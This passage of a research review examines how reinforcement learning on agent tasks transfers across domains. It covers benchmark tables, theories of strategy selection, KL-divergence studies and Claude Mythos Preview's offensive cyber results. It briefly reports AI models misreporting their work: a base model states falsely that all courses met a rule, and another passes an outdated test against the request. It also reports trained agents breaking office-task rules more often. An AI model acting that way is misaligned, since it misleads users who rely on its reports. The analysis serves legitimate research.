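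In the office case, the agent had to plan a student's courses, all at second-year level. The base model noted this rule and ruled out STAT1010, a first-year statistics course. Later, while rearranging the schedule to fix an overloaded semester, it put STAT1010 back in and then stated that every course met the rule. The trained model chose a second-year English course instead and moved another course out of the overloaded semester.

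In the software case, the agent had to change a program so that it preserved certain characters, including line breaks. The base model did this correctly at first, but then changed its code to satisfy an old test that required the program to remove a final line break. The trained model recognised that the old test contradicted the new requirement and kept its code.

In both cases, the trained agent checked a local fix against the original request before accepting it. This check requires some knowledge of course catalogues or code, which the model already had, but is otherwise the same for a full semester as for a failing test. Agentic planning, in Carlsmith's sense, also includes keeping an objective fixed while revising the steps towards it.

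The researchers drew these illustrative cases only from tasks that the trained model had passed and the base model had failed, so the trained model was bound to look more careful. Reading the tasks that only the base model passed would show how often the trained model drops a requirement that the base model kept.

Statistics from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid this problem, though they measure the habits less directly. The share of attempts in which the agent ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The agent also reread less of what it had already seen, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. These figures are consistent with better checking and more focused work. They do not measure the habit in the example, keeping track of the overall requirements. The paired cases are the only evidence for that habit.

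### Five training sets for one model

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used reinforcement learning alone to train five copies of an NVIDIA model, each on one of Surge's data sets. They tested almost every copy only on work related to its training, so most of this table concerns near transfer. The exceptions are the last two rows, which test the copy trained on documents in office automation.

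| Trained on | Test | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 86.9 | 92.1 | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| | DeepSWE | 27.9 | 32.6 | +4.7 (−0.7 to 9.8) |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1, training harness | 63.9 | 70.3 | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1, new harness | 65.8 | 67.4 | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 73.3 | 72.8 | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
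| Requests with many constraints | AdvancedIF | 50.6 | 58.3 | +7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) |
| | MultiChallenge (conversations) | 58.3 | 66.6 | +8.3 (5.5 to 11.2) |
| | IFBench, all constraints | 72.3 | 76.8 | +4.5 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| | IFBench, line indentation only | 56.9 | 33.3 | −23.6 (−36.1 to −9.7) |
| Office tool use | AutomationBench | 14.8 | 27.5 | +12.7 (9.3 to 16.2) |
| | AutomationBench, tasks with a broken rule (lower is better) | 37.3 | 32.5 | −4.8 (−8.5 to −1.2) |
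| Charts | Chartography, with tools | 39.4 | 50.6 | +11.2 (7.5 to 15.0) |
| | Chartography, without tools | 15.9 | 16.1 | +0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |
| | OCR-Reasoning, without tools | 66.2 | 65.9 | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.1) |
| Documents | GDP.pdf | 10.4 | 24.2 | +13.8 (7.8 to 20.2) |
| | AutomationBench | 13.5 | 21.5 | +8.0 (5.2 to 11.0) |
| | AutomationBench, tasks with a broken rule (lower is better) | 34.7 | 40.0 | +5.3 (1.7 to 9.0) |

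Some skills were narrower than the headline gains suggest. The software copy improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness it had trained with, but showed no clear gain in Terminus 2, an unfamiliar harness in which Kimi appeared to gain 14.6 points. It also did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, although that test used a familiar harness and resembled the training tasks.

The copy trained on charts did not improve on Chartography without its tools, because it had learned to measure charts by writing code and could not run any. The copy trained on constraints learned to avoid bold text and other markup that a strict checker might reject. On one kind of request, this caution led it to put indented lines inside a code block more often, and the unindented markers around the block broke the required pattern.

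The document result is the best evidence of far transfer in the set. The agent was trained to answer questions about PDF files, which it could page through, enlarge, search and analyse in Python. AutomationBench tests it on office jobs done through services such as e-mail and online spreadsheets, none of which appeared in the training.

One task was to convert invoices into dollars at the most recent exchange rates and enter them in a tracking spreadsheet. The base model failed to find the spreadsheet, used rates it remembered and recorded wrong amounts. The trained model kept searching until it found the spreadsheet, which contained dated rates, and used the latest ones. Its training on document questions had rewarded finding values in the source over recalling them, and that habit carried over to the invoice task.

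Rule-following did not transfer in the same way. The document copy broke at least one rule in 40.0% of the office tasks, up from 34.7%, while the copy trained on office tools broke rules less often than before. The difference may come from the rewards, since the reward for office tool use fell to zero or below when the agent changed something it should have left alone, and the document reward had no such penalty. An agent that gets further with its tasks also has more opportunities to break a rule. In either case, training can make an agent more capable in a new domain without making it more careful there. Unwanted habits such as seeking reward could also spread.

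An earlier Surge experiment, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer shop, then tested it three times on the 108 Toolathlon tasks, which include grading coursework and managing servers. Its average score rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%, while the share it solved at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Much of the gain therefore came from the model more consistently solving tasks it could already solve occasionally.

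### Tools, effort and presentation

Some of these gains could come from familiar tools rather than better working habits. The office training set included terminal work and file management, which software agents do constantly, and it reused some of Toolathlon's tools. Terminal-Bench 2, the test closest to plain terminal work, showed the smallest gain. This is evidence against the familiar-tools explanation, but 89 tasks are too few to be conclusive. The document copy's improvement on AutomationBench is harder to attribute to familiar tools, because its training included none of the services the test uses.

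Another possibility is that trained agents simply work longer. In the office run, an attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could earn a reward of up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several tools and finishing normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may have taught the model to attempt and finish more tasks, and they did not train a version without it. The model went from solving none of Toolathlon's office tasks to solving 16.5%, which could happen if it had previously been giving up or delivering nothing that could pass.

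Measures of effort changed in different directions after training. After office training, the model made slightly fewer lookup calls on SWE-Bench Pro and wrote much shorter changes. Kimi's median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. But the customer-support model took more turns on Toolathlon (33.2 versus 27.9), and the Nemotron copies wrote 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens as the base model, with the highest ratio on SWE-Bench Pro V2. A model can take fewer steps and still think longer at each one. Extra effort might also be part of the habit, since checking takes time, so even a comparison at equal token use would not fully separate the two explanations.

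Output conventions explained many of the apparent gains from mathematics training, but they are a less likely cause here. SWE-Bench Pro runs tests on the finished code, so a model cannot pass by wording its answer better. Conventions matter more where the text itself is graded, as the drop in bold markup on IFBench suggests.

Another weakness of the office run is that its SFT stage used sessions from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. Those sessions covered only office tasks, but they could have passed on Kimi K2.6's general way of working, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of reinforcement learning. The Nemotron copies were not trained on a stronger model's sessions, so their results show that reinforcement learning alone can transfer a habit from documents to office automation. However, they do not test transfer from office work to software engineering.

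### Results from other groups

Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed independent support, though only for transfer within terminal work. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports broader transfer, from reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments to other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. It also describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse, so Xiaomi trained separate specialist models before combining them.

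*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes its results on several tool-use benchmarks to generalisation, because its reinforcement learning did not include the benchmarks' environments or tools. But that training covered programming, web search and 1,827 synthetic environments for other tasks, so the benchmarks mainly test transfer to unfamiliar tools rather than to a new kind of work. In *Agent-World* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained in synthetic tool environments beat its starting model on SWE-bench Verified and two versions of Terminal-Bench. This shows transfer to a new kind of work only to the extent that those environments left out programming.

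*rStar2-Agent* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model as an agent on mathematics problems alone. It found that this improved reasoning in other domains but had no effect on unrelated general tasks. The tests outside mathematics covered science questions, tool use and instruction following.

None of these groups trained a model only on office work and then tested it on software, so they do not independently replicate the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ToolStar, an existing data set for tool use, produced no significant improvement in agent performance, whereas the paper's own synthetic tasks produced large gains, which it attributes to their difficulty and variety. Like Surge, the researchers were comparing their own training material with the alternatives, but the null result shows that practice with tools is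 not enough by itself.

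## What reinforcement learning changes in the model

Training on one kind of task changes how a model performs on another, but test scores don't show what the training altered. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it lacked or only elicits ones it already had. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to confine an agent's planning to one domain. If training only makes existing behaviour more frequent, a developer could learn roughly what a trained agent might do in an unfamiliar domain by sampling the base model there many times. If training also adds abilities, that check would miss them.

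### New abilities or more reliable ones

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that, on the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. For two of those problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as the solutions it tends to write itself.

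In one run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 steadily fell. Part of the fall occurs because a trained model's answers vary less. But when the researchers made its sampling random enough to match the base model's variety, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. A model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so imitation can add abilities that these reinforcement-learning runs did not.

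Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's count, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The evidence from probabilities is weaker because it covers only two problems. All the tests asked for a single written answer, and the paper suggests that the lack of interaction with an environment may be one reason no new abilities appeared.

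Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Gemma on mathematics, found that Pass@1024 can move in either direction.

| Model | Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| | AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| | CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| | BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
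| Gemma | MATH500 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| | BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The clearest gains are on BoxNet, the puzzle about moving coloured boxes, where both base models rarely succeeded. After training, Qwen solved 51 of the 100 puzzles at least once, up from 34. Gemma solved 14 more puzzles than before but succeeded less often overall, because it gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and only 1,011 correct answers on the new ones.

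A rise in Pass@1024 still doesn't prove that a model has a new ability. If training raises the success rate on a puzzle from 0.02% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 19% to 99%, even though the model could already solve the puzzle. A base model that fails a puzzle 1,024 times may also have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Pass@N therefore can't separate what a model was unable to do from what it almost never did. The difference may hardly matter to someone relying on the base model's record, who would have been surprised either way when Gemma usually solved the BoxNet puzzle after training, having never solved it before.

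### Combining known skills

A model could also learn something new by combining skills it already has, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), they showed in a controlled synthetic setting that training on problems that combine skills can produce new reasoning skills.

*Composition-RL* joins two mathematics problems so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after training on pairs and 46.4% after training on the original problems. The other three model sizes scored 10 to 29 points higher with pairs.

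Longer chains might only show that a model can keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied length separately from structure using Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models handled problems with more numbers than in training and produced new tree shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees with most of the calculation in the right-hand branch.

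Practising skills separately seems to be much less effective than practising them together. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69% on each, but the models usually failed when a problem required both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a different kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The paper applies this to agents, which must use one tool's output to decide what to do next. If that is right, long agent tasks are more likely than isolated exercises to produce combinations of skills that the base model rarely or never managed.

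### Matching strategies to problems

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model had learned for arithmetic with eleven scrambled symbols instead of ordinary numbers. Each problem gave a series of operations and either the starting value or the result, and the model had to find the other. It could work forward through the operations or backward by undoing them.

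Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach one copy of the model to work forward, another to work backward and a third to do either. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, accuracy levelled off near 60% for the forward-only copy and 50% for the backward-only copy, while the copy with both strategies reached at least 95%. That copy had learned to work forward when the problem asked for a result and backward when it asked for a starting value. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at carrying out a strategy when the problems were harder than those used in SFT. The researchers regard skill composition as an example of this improvement in carrying out a strategy. They saw no strategy emerge that the model had not already learned.

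Cheng and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of how such choices carry over to problems outside the training set. In their model, an answer to a prompt *x* comes in two stages. The language model first picks a strategy *z* from a fixed list and then writes an answer *y* by carrying it out:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Each prompt has a list of numerical features, written φ(*x*), which represents what the model has registered about it. The overlap between a target prompt *x*′ and a training prompt *xᵢ* is

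*c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*) = ⟨φ(*x*′), φ(*xᵢ*)⟩ / ‖φ(*xᵢ*)‖²

The numerator multiplies the two lists feature by feature and adds up the products. The overlap is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if the prompts share no features.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the probability of a strategy on the target prompt after training for a time *t*, where π₀ is the base model:

π*ₜ*(*z* | *x*′) ∝ π₀(*z* | *x*′) × ∏*ᵢ* [π*ₜ*(*z* | *xᵢ*) / π₀(*z* | *xᵢ*)]^*c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*)

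The trained model's probability for a strategy is the base model's probability multiplied by a term for each training prompt, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each term is the factor by which training changed the strategy's probability on that prompt, raised to the power of the overlap.

Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both the only training prompt and the target. Training changes the probabilities on the training prompt to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04. If the overlap is 1, the target probabilities change in the same way. If it is 0.5, the probability of C on the target falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. If it is 0, the target probabilities don't change.

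The theorem also describes where training ends up. Give each strategy a total score by adding the overlaps of all the training prompts on which it works, and let *S* be the set of strategies with the highest total. By the end of training, the model uses only strategies in *S* on the target, in the same proportions as before. If *M* is the set of strategies that work on the target, the probability of picking a working one becomes

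π₀(*S* ∩ *M* | *x*′) / π₀(*S* | *x*′)

If training favours A and B equally, *S* contains both. Together they had a probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, B rises to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and C falls to 0. The table shows the chance of success when only one strategy solves the target task, assuming the model carries it out correctly. The last column shows the result of SFT on demonstrations that all used A.

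| Strategy that solves the target | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The same training therefore produces positive transfer to one task and complete forgetting of another. Reinforcement learning preserves B because it rewards any strategy that works, whereas SFT reinforces only the strategy the teacher demonstrated. SFT does better if the teacher's strategy also suits the target task, which may be why it sometimes beats reinforcement learning outside mathematics.

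These results depend on strong assumptions. The list of strategies and the features stay fixed, although training can change a real model's features. The training prompts do not overlap (the proof also works under a somewhat weaker condition), and the model can learn to answer every training problem correctly with any strategy that works on it. Training takes tiny steps, and the penalty for moving away from the base model shrinks towards zero but never disappears. Turning strategy probabilities into success rates also requires assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the target.

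A normal training run is unlikely to reach an end result this extreme. If A works on every relevant training problem and B works on all but one, *S* contains only A, and B eventually disappears along with C.

### Changes in how models solve problems

In one programming example, a model lost a strategy after training. The problem, from CodeContests, was to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Qwen's base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After training on mathematics and some code, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, its successes rose from 0 to 74.

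The theory can explain both changes, since training may have suppressed the first strategy and favoured the second. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure feature overlap in the real models, so they could not have predicted which problem would gain and which would lose. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning never creates new ones.

To test more directly whether training shifted Qwen's strategies, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after on each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the main method, or "route", in each answer and grouped answers with the same route. It was not shown which version had written each answer. Working by hand and writing a program could count as the same route if the underlying method matched.

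The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. On one programming question, the base model used three routes and the trained model used the most common of them every time. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question used. On another programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

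A route absent from the base model's 16 answers may just be uncommon. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, a set of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing it. A second set of 16 base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first, and comparing the two sets would show how much of the 12.7% is due to training. The fall in the average is more reliable because it compares equal numbers of answers. Neither figure covers BoxNet, where the range of problems the models could solve grew most.

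### How far training moves a model from its base

Another way to study the change is to measure how far a model's outputs move from those of its base. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

The KL divergence from the base model is zero when the trained model's distribution matches the base model's. In the example with three strategies, it is ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22 after reinforcement learning and ln(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69 after SFT on strategy A.

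Huan and colleagues found a similar difference in the Qwen models they had trained on the same mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the KL divergence was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. After SFT on solutions without thinking, it was 0.372 and 0.283. The tokens chosen by the trained models were on average 0.98 places down the base model's ranking of possible next tokens after reinforcement learning, and 10.6 places down after SFT.

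Some of their other comparisons are less convincing. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, 14 tokens had changed rank after reinforcement learning, compared with 158 after SFT. But these are raw counts, and a longer reply has more tokens that can change. They also measured movement in the model's internal activations. On non-reasoning tests, the average movement was similar, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT on thinking solutions, even though the reinforcement learning model improved on those tests and the SFT model did much worse.

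In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which measurements predict forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning and SFT with many settings for each, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT.

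To find out why, they used a small image classifier, because training a large language model to completion with reinforcement learning is expensive. The classifier had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Its new task was to label even numbers with any even digit and odd numbers with any odd digit, so many different labellings were equally correct. KL divergence from the original classifier, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing. Changes in weights explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

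Two further experiments suggest that the size of the shift matters more than the training method. SFT on labels chosen to keep the classifier as close as possible to its original behaviour caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained a language model only on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that also used wrong answers, but took all its examples from sources other than the model, behaved like SFT. These chemistry results support the explanation that training a model on its own text prevents much of the forgetting.

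The same paper casts doubt on a report that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced that result to a number format too coarse to record small changes. When they used a more precise format, the trained models performed just as well, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights. A small change in behaviour can therefore involve changes throughout the network.

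Theoretical results conflict on what reinforcement learning does without a penalty for moving away from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that it still settles on the successful behaviour closest to the base model. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, it eventually leaves only the successful strategy that was most common at the start. In the example, B would survive under the first result but not the second. The proofs idealise training in different ways. The conflict could matter in practice because many developers leave out the penalty.

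### From puzzles to mathematics

A low KL divergence helps explain why a model keeps its old skills, but not how training could improve its performance in a subject it never practised. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues looked for an explanation in the steps of a model's written reasoning (*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, ICML 2026).

They began with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had been through SFT but no reinforcement learning. They trained it to imitate a DeepSeek model's correct solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, then trained it on the same kinds of puzzle with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. Neither stage included mathematics problems. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 difficult competition problems.

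| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| With a bonus for unusual solutions | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The model picked up reasoning habits from SFT on puzzles and used them in mathematics. A trained classifier labelled passages of its reasoning as one of nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking, trying a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model hardly ever hypothesised or backtracked, and it checked its work an average of 0.1 times per solution. After SFT, it hypothesised 2.0 times, backtracked 0.4 times and checked its work 4.0 times.

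Reinforcement learning then lengthened the chains of computing and checking. The longest unbroken run rose from an average of 3.2 steps to 6.6, while hypothesising fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that as the model got better at puzzles, its first approach usually worked, so trying alternatives rarely earned a reward. The first approach fails more often on hard mathematics problems.

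The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a bonus for correct solutions that contained reasoning the SFT model would have been unlikely to write. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising partly recovered and Pass@32 rose to 36%. But the link between the changes in reasoning and the higher Pass@32 is weak, because on the 16 problems that only this version solved, 21 of 24 successful attempts contained none of the recovery patterns the researchers looked for. They also chose the checkpoint with the best mathematics results, which favours the bonus.

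Thirty-two attempts are too few to establish that the rise in Pass@32 reflects an expansion of what the model can solve, as the paper claims, rather than better use of abilities it already had. When Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on the 2024 AIME, the base model still trailed the trained model after 256 attempts but led after 1,024. Much of the overall gain also came from imitating a stronger model, especially on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning alone added six problems on OlymMATH-Hard and almost nothing to Pass@1. This still resembles the division of labour that Yao and colleagues proposed for terminal agents, in which reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model combines steps it already knows.

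The loss of backtracking contrasts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning made agents better at recovering from mistakes. Their agents acted over many turns and received feedback when an action failed, so recovering could earn a reward. The puzzle model had to find its own mistakes within a single written solution. Whether training strengthens or weakens recovery probably depends on how often the training tasks require it.

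### Predictions for an agent in a new domain

If reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, a narrowly trained agent in a new domain will make only the kinds of plans its base model could already make, though it may make some of them far more often. Sampling the base model would reveal many of these plans but not how common each will become after training, and it could miss a plan that the base model makes less than once in a thousand attempts.

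If reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills, sampling the base model would be even less informative. An agent trained on long tasks might combine familiar steps into a plan that the base model could not keep coherent. This should be less likely when the agent trains on isolated tool calls.

Under the strategy-selection theory, transfer depends on what the new domain has in common with the training tasks. If training on office work favours multi-step planning over answering at once, planning should become more common on prompts that share features with the training prompts and stay at its old level on those that don't. A task's subject may be a poor predictor of this overlap, because a model could represent requests for long pieces of work similarly whether they concern a timetable or a computer program. Selection could also restrict planning to certain kinds of problem if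 the model learns to use different strategies for different kinds, as the small arithmetic model did. However, that model was trained on both kinds of problem, and an agent trained in only one domain would not be.

The KL measurements suggest that reinforcement learning leaves much of the base model's behaviour intact. If the base model already plans in a new domain, the trained agent will probably still plan there and keep most of its skill. Training that causes little forgetting is therefore a poor way to produce a narrowly competent system.

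The puzzle experiment suggests that an agent may abandon a bad plan sooner in a new domain if it often had to recover from failed actions during training than if its first approach usually succeeded.

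## Abilities of frontier models that were not trained for directly

Most of the studies so far add one round of training to a known model and measure what changes. Developers of the most capable models combine many kinds of training and publish little about that training. These models sometimes do well at tasks for which the developer reports no specific training, and transfer is one possible explanation. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software.

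### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview could do both on request for previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them on its own.

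Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. They attribute the abilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives further scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model on isolated security challenges and on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the takeover would take a person 20 hours.

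| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts | Carlini and colleagues |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Average steps completed on the 32-step network | 16 | 22 | AISI |
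| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |

The Firefox result is narrower than it looks. Anthropic found that nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. Across both this test and a second version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited only one.

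The network result shows how a modest general improvement can look like a new ability. If an agent has the same independent chance of success at each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the whole sequence about 3% of the time with a 90% chance per step and about 27% of the time with a 96% chance. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry. But in the actual result, the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. AISI describes the progress on isolated challenges as continued improvement and reserves "significant improvement" for the multi-step simulations. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had mainly become better at working on its own for a long time.

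AISI cautions that its networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. At first, the model failed to complete a second network, which simulates industrial equipment. It later completed that network in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend was already steep. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI security capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight previously.

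Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, where Epoch AI considers the jump clear, but it is less sure of a jump in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

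### Transfer or security training?

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks direct reinforcement learning on attack and defence is the more likely cause. Millidge presents this as speculation made without inside information, and does not discuss Anthropic's statement to the contrary.

The argument starts from the claim that security is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). There is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on, and a program can check whether an attack worked far more easily than a model can produce one. Anthropic already had the software for running coding agents in isolation, and its safety audits had given it experience in building security tests. Earlier coding practice would have made the model able to succeed sometimes, which reinforcement learning needs to start.

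Millidge also points to the pattern of scores, which improved greatly in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a large jump in one ability usually comes from training environments built for it, whereas a larger pretraining run produces broad but modest gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, likewise took the lack of progress in biology as a sign that the model was "tuned to particular things".

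This pattern does little to distinguish the two explanations. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, running experiments and debugging, so transfer from programming should help security much more than biology. An exploit either works or fails, so steady progress in the underlying skills could produce a sudden rise in success, as in the 32-step example.

Epoch AI's comparison of two versions of the model is more informative. An early internal checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in security, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have come late in development, which suggests that it came from post-training rather than the model's size. But reinforcement learning on ordinary programming would also happen at that stage.

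Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than Millidge's inference from scores, because Anthropic knows what it trained on. The statement makes a large programme of training on attacks unlikely, but it leaves room for a good deal of related practice, such as repairing security flaws, where a model may have to trigger a flaw before it can confirm the repair. The training section of the *System Card* lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training". It names no domains for reinforcement learning, so it does not settle the matter. Anthropic attributes the model's overall jump in capability to specific advances by human researchers but does not identify them.

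### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a list of the training environments showing how many tasks involved security, including defensive security, and whether the synthetic data contained recorded security work. Anthropic could also publish security and coding scores for checkpoints throughout the run. If both scores rose together before the model had been trained on any security tasks, that would support transfer. A sharp rise in security scores alone, soon after those tasks were added, would support Millidge's view.

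The cleanest test is to train two copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on general programming with no security tasks and the other on a mix that includes them. Outsiders could do this with an open model. Millidge predicts that, with similar training, existing open models could reach similar security skills within about a year. If they did, it would show that direct training is sufficient, but not that Anthropic used it. A large security gain in the copy trained without security tasks would likewise make Anthropic's account more plausible without proving it.

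To test whether the ability existed before reinforcement learning, researchers could sample the earlier model many times on the same tasks. If it occasionally produced working exploits, later training may mostly have made an existing ability reliable.

### Will training on checkable tasks generalise?

The same disagreement is part of a larger dispute about where AI is heading. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026), a June essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how the leading laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will teach a model to make progress on almost any open-ended problem despite errors and ambiguity. The model could then learn what it needs for a new job while doing it, without further training.

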